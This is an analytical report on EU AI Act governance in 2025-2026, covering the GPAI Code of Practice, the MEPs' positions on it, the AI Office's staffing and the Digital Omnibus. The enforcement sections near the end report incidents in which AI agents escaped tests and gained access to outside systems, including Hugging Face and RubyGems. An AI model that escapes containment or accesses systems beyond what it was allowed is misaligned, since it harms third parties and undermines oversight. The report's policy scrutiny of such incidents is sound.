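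The AI Office sees much more. It receives the full safety framework within five business days after the company approves it, and normally the full model report by the time the model goes on the market.

The final Code provides for less publication than the second draft but about as much as the third, which already limited publication to what was necessary. The MEPs were therefore right that the public would see less than the drafters had once planned, but their claim that the measure had been removed does not match the published text. The chairs may have restored the measure after the protests, or the presentation on 3 July may have made a narrowing sound like a deletion. If the chairs did restore it, the open letter of 4 July probably influenced them more than the questions MEPs sent one day before publication.

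The condition is still a weakness, because the company is the first to judge whether publication is necessary. If the company decides it isn't, outsiders have no report on which to base an objection, and only the AI Office would know enough to disagree.

Benifei's claim about copyright is only partly right. Gilbert + Tobin point out that companies must now comply with widely used machine-readable signals by which rightsholders refuse the use of their works, whereas the third draft required only best efforts. But companies have to keep their web crawlers away from piracy sites only if courts or public authorities recognise the sites as persistent and repeated infringers. *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing by Parliament's research service (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), reports that civil society representatives, including rightsholders, saw improvements but remained dissatisfied.

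### From criticism to support

On 16 July Benifei and McNamara welcomed the Code in a joint statement, which Parliament issued as a press release. They called it a "compromise that retains core protections" (MLex, *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice*, 2025) and a "necessary first layer of protection" (Agence Europe, *AI Code of Practice*).

CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025) gives the fullest account. Its headline attributes the statement to the working group, but the statement came from the group's two co-chairs. They acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had affected the drafting, but thought the final Code balanced the concerns of industry and civil society. They called on all providers to sign the Code and apply it in full, and warned against purely symbolic signatures. They also urged the Commission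 and the member states to resist attempts to dilute the Code, and said its effect would depend on the AI Office.

The criticism of 9 July and the support of 16 July are mostly consistent, since one can think a text too weak and still want companies to follow it. The questions were about how the Commission had handled the text. By 16 July the text was final, but it was still unclear whether companies would sign it. If the largest providers had refused, the AI Office would have had no agreed account of their duties in the year before it could enforce them. Shortly before publication, 46 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had also asked for a two-year postponement. An attack on the Code by the MEPs who had negotiated the Act would have helped the campaign for delay.

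The support is harder to reconcile with the March letter. Its signatories had wanted Virkkunen to reject, as a last resort, a Code that did not reflect their reading of the Act, and the final Code still lets a company rule out risks to fundamental rights. By that standard, Benifei should have called for its rejection, or at least explained why he no longer did. "Compromise" fairly describes what he accepted, but "retains core protections" overstates what he had won on the point that mattered most in March. This criticism does not apply to McNamara, who had not signed the letter.

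### Industry's objections and the signatures

Industry groups thought the Code still went too far. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) quoted a statement from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Boniface de Champris, who works on policy for the CCIA in Europe, told the press that the Code was too prescriptive and went beyond the Act. He acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures, but thought the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse. The Information Technology Industry Council was more reserved, and said companies would have to decide whether the Code was workable. Marcelin and Apraxine note that some representatives of large technology companies welcomed the changes.

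Voss and the CCIA both thought the Code departed from the Act, but in opposite directions. The complaint about the burden is weak for the safety chapter, because the chairs wrote it assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. They warned that this might not last, citing estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to use its powers to keep the top tier small. If the Commission raises the threshold by delegated act, Parliament will be able to veto the change, a power it lacked over the Code.

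The Commission rejected the request for a postponement, and its spokesperson said, "There is no grace period." But Gil Gasiola reported that the Commission also promised signatories that, for the first year, the AI Office would respond to gaps in their compliance by cooperating with them.

The AI Office published the list of signatories at the beginning of August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, as did Mistral, although it had asked for the delay. Meta, which develops the Llama models, refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, leaving out those on transparency and copyright, although the co-chairs had asked for the Code to be adopted in full. Gil Gasiola had expected problems with partial signatures, but from providers without systemic-risk models, which the Act suggests may limit themselves to the transparency and copyright chapters.

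### Lagodinsky's complaint about energy data

Lagodinsky, one of the MEPs behind the July questions, did not accept the compromise. The Act requires providers to keep information on the energy their models consume, but the Code exempts them in some cases where the data are missing. On 29 July he called this a loophole that violated the Act and urged the Commission to address it when assessing the Code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission and the AI Board endorsed the Code three days later. By the end of October he had complained to the European Ombudsman, according to Bertuzzi (2025).

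The Commission's reply to him is the closest thing on record to an answer to the MEPs' objections. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission said it could decide only whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it to match the Act. On that view, once the chairs have finished, the Commission cannot act on an MEP's objection to a single measure unless the objection is serious enough to make the whole Code inadequate.

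The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). She asked the Commission to address the energy exemption and to explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to give the Code general validity, an option Parliament and the Council abolished in July 2026. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* listed the inquiry as open in spring 2026.

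## Scrutiny of the AI Office's staff, powers and enforcement

Once the Code was finished, the MEPs turned to whether the AI Office could enforce the AI Act. Benifei wanted the Office to have more experts and wider powers. In 2026 Parliament and the Council widened the Office's powers through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems. The S&D Group had promised to oppose any delay, but most of its members voted for the Omnibus.

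### Too few experts

Benifei's first complaints were about the AI Office's openness. Stieffatre's *European Parliament's monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources* reports that he told IMCO on 27 January 2025 that the Commission was drafting its guidelines on prohibited AI practices without transparency. He said that outsiders could not see the latest version and that the Commission was paying too little attention to warnings about harm to individuals. The prohibitions began to apply six days later. Andreas Schwab of the European People's Party (EPP) told IMCO the same day as Benifei that more staff were needed, but he was reporting on the Digital Markets Act.

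By 2026 the AI Office's staffing was a problem. Days before the enforcement powers began, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the New York Times had put the AI safety unit at about 40 people in September. The two figures probably describe the same unit, and neither covers the whole Office. The Code's chairs had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, which would leave the unit with roughly three to eight people per company to read reports, test models and follow up on incidents.

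More money might not solve the Office's staffing problem. When Benifei and McNamara met national parliamentarians in April 2026, a Portuguese member said the Commission's difficulty in staffing the Office was telling. According to Keuten, Benifei agreed that Europe struggles to attract and keep experts because private companies offer much better conditions. He wanted recruitment rules that would bring in the best people in every field, not only those with a strong sense of duty or a passion for AI ethics.

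At the same meeting, Benifei said that eight member states had a central contact authority by March 2026. Germany and Lithuania had chosen a single authority, Spain and Ireland were dividing the work among several, and Austria and Croatia had named none. Benifei feared a repeat of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which national regulators have had unequal resources and enforcement has been fragmented. He asked whether the new authorities had enough money and independence. He also said that the Act's negotiators had given the AI Office so much responsibility to avoid fragmentation, and that the omnibus would strengthen the office considerably.

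### The S&D Group's letter of November 2025

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025. Eight days earlier, after a draft had leaked, six S&D members wrote to Virkkunen. Unlike the letters about the Code, the S&D Group's *Safeguarding Europe's Regulatory Leadership in the Upcoming Digital Omnibus* (2025) was a party initiative, on the group's letterhead and with positions taken in its name. Benifei signed as the AI Act's rapporteur. The other signatories were:

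- Alex Agius Saliba, the group's vice-president for digital policy
- Birgit Sippel and Laura Ballarin, its coordinators in LIBE and IMCO
- Christel Schaldemose, rapporteur on the Digital Services Act
- Romana Jerković, rapporteur on the EU's digital identity rules

They devoted much of the letter to data protection. On the AI Act, they objected to the Commission's plan to amend a law not yet fully in force, and to do so without a fact-based assessment. They opposed any delay, or "stop the clock", arguing that it would create legal uncertainty and leave people exposed to the harms the Act addresses. They said the Commission should instead finish the technical standards and the AI Office's guidance quickly.

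The only change the signatories ruled out was the removal of Article 27, which requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. They did not object to wider powers for the AI Office.

Other groups soon made similar complaints. Stieffatre reported letters from Renew and the Greens in *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan*. Leïla Chaibi of The Left was also preparing a written question about the influence of American technology lobbies, with about thirty co-signatories, including S&D members.

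### The argument over delay and central powers

High-risk systems include those that employers, schools and police forces use to make important decisions about people. Most of the rules for them were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the standards companies needed to work out how to comply were not ready. Supporters of the omnibus argued that companies needed more time. McNamara said the aim was "legal certainty by extending certain timelines", according to the European Parliament's press release on the final vote. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, wanted to make it easier to build technology companies in Europe and to remove duplicate rules for machinery.

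Both sides claimed to be defending legal certainty. The S&D signatories had a reasonable case in November, when faster work on standards still looked like an alternative to delay and a change of date would penalise companies that had prepared on time. By spring 2026 the standards were still missing, so keeping the August date would have meant enforcing the rules without them. Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported on 5 March that the shadow rapporteurs wanted a delay.

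The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted that most stakeholders had welcomed the Commission's digital package. It also warned that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original negotiations.

The Commission also proposed giving itself more control over when the high-risk rules would start and moving more supervision from national authorities to the AI Office. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Act Omnibus*, reported widespread resistance in Parliament, with several amendments to limit or neutralise the change. After the final deal, the conservative ECR Group still complained that the law risked concentrating power in the Commission. Benifei's argument about fragmentation supported central supervision, since a central office can apply the same rules to a company everywhere in the EU. However, giving new duties to a unit of 40 people achieves little unless it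 also gains staff.

Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, presented the proposal to the working group on 4 February 2026 and exchanged views with members, according to the European Parliament. The MEPs who monitored her office could question her about plans to enlarge its role before Parliament settled its position.

McNamara had a similar dual role. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported in January that he was LIBE's rapporteur on the omnibus, alongside Kokalari for IMCO, while he was still co-chair of the working group. He could use what he had learned from the AI Office in the negotiations, but he was now also responsible for the law whose application he was supposed to scrutinise, which made him a less independent critic. The S&D Group had no rapporteur on the file, but Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian MEP, followed it for the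 group in LIBE, according to Fakti.bg.

### What the S&D Group won and conceded

Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to Parliament's summary, members wanted fixed dates for the high-risk rules, which would mean the Commission no longer controlled the timetable. They also wanted the clause on adequate resources for the AI Office to mention sufficient staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, though the wording did not guarantee a specific number of posts.

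Members accepted that the AI Office should supervise AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines, such as ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a very large search engine. A national authority could step in if the Commission had not opened proceedings over the same infringement. The final law also strengthened the Office's role over systems built on general-purpose models when the same company makes both.

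Negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May. The table compares the group's demands with the results. It draws on Parliament's summaries of its March position and final text. It also uses the trade association European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources* for registration and training, and Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue* (2026) for machinery.

| S&D position, November 2025 | Result in 2026 |
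|---|---|
| No delay | Rules for listed high-risk uses start in December 2027, 16 months late; rules for AI in regulated products start in August 2028, a year late |
| Keep Article 27 | Parliament's summary of its March position lists no change to it |
| No change to scope or definitions | A narrower definition of "safety component"; sector-specific rules for AI in machinery |
| Keep registration duties | Parliament's March position restored a duty the Commission wanted to drop, with a simpler procedure |
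| Better AI literacy | Parliament's March position kept a duty on companies to support staff training |
| No wider use of sensitive data to correct bias | Wider use, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards |

The group lost on its clearest demand, which concerned delay, and on part of the Act's scope. It had more success on the duties that the Commission had wanted to remove from companies.

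Vigenin gave the plenary a more favourable account, crediting the S&D Group with preventing weaker rules on transparency, supervision and fundamental rights, keeping the training duty, and securing a new ban on "nudifiers", AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. The ban is a real gain, but it had broad support across Parliament. *AI Omnibus deal puts an end to "nudifiers"* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026) presented it as an achievement of Renew's negotiators, and the Greens also welcomed it.

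Amnesty International and eight other organisations disagreed with Vigenin's account. They urged Parliament and the Council to reject the deal, arguing that it weakened the Act and made it normal to reopen fundamental rights protections through simplification laws. In the final debate, the Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while several groups to their right thought the law simplified too little (Pisonero Hernández, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*).

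On 16 June 2026 Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Among S&D members, 114 voted for it, 4 voted against and 11 abstained, according to the European Parliament's voting record. Agius Saliba, who had signed the November letter, voted in favour. The French Socialists broke with the group. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that they largely abstained and that some opposed the text in the decisive vote.

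The law would have passed by 309 votes to 182 even if all 129 S&D members who took part had voted against it and everyone else had voted as they did. Opposing it would also have meant giving up the ban on nudifiers and letting the high-risk rules apply in August without standards. These reasons make the group's vote understandable, but it was still a retreat from the letter's firm opposition to any delay.

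### Enforcement since August 2026

The delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Office's power to enforce them began as planned on 2 August. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the first formal requests for information went out about three weeks later. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission asked companies how they protect their models, allow independent outside testing and monitor the models after release. Uuk said OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were reportedly among the recipients. Meta had refused to sign the Code, but the Act still binds it.

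Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Virkkunen disclosed in mid-October that the AI Office had sent requests for information, and that Euronews linked them to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. The Office had reportedly found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen named almost the same topics as the earlier requests covered, so the requests disclosed in October may not have been separate ones. Uuk, quoted by Soares, called information requests necessary but not enough on their own to enforce the Act.

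### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The Commission may have trouble using its powers over these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around a product's entry to the market. He said experts have not agreed on what the AI Office can do before then.

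The Commission says the duties of companies with the most advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. It can also argue that Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent that breaks into a working company has plainly affected the real world. But the companies intended to test their agents in isolation, and a court might decide that an escape does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one.

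The other argument depends on which models were involved. Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was one of the two models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A provider can hardly rely on an exclusion for models not on the EU market if its model was already on that market at the time.

The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required under the Act on an earlier incident. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission evidently thinks that the Act covers at least some accidents during testing.

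Benifei told Soares that the AI Office had the powers it needed and could "ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models placed on the EU market". He asked the Commission to give the Office the political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately. He also wanted clearer rules and dissuasive fines, but no ban on research. The recall power he described applies to models on the market, which leaves open what the Office can do about unreleased models.

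Axel Voss, the German EPP member who signed the March 2025 letter with Benifei, was at least as critical. According to Uuk's newsletter, he said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast changes. He put more weight than Benifei on how the Commission itself worked, and less on what it should give the AI Office. Because Voss is in the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, his criticism is harder to dismiss as opposition from the left.

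### The call for liability rules

AI Office fines do not compensate people harmed by a company's model. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that Benifei made this point in October 2026. He argued that victims still struggle to prove who was at fault and what caused the damage, especially when an AI system acts on its own. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make compensation claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

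Agius Saliba took up the demand in a plenary debate on 22 October. He said withdrawing the directive "was a big mistake" and urged the Commission to propose it again, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. He also rejected self-regulation by large technology companies and called for a global forum on AI that would include the United States and China.

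Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wanted a liability act that covers testing and development as well as finished products. Her proposal deals more directly with the summer's incidents than simply returning to the old directive would. Voss also supported liability, mandatory testing before release, and international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Voss's EPP colleague Kokalari opposed new rules. She said that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which did not yet apply. She also said that Europe could shape global rules only if it led in developing AI as well. Jozef Síkela replied for the Commission that it had supported the directive, but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

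The Product Liability Directive only partly addresses Benifei's concern. It lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software. A business whose systems an AI agent has damaged would have to rely on national law, where the problems of proof Benifei described remain. Síkela's point about the Council is harder to answer, because Parliament cannot pass a liability law without the agreement of the governments that resisted the last one.
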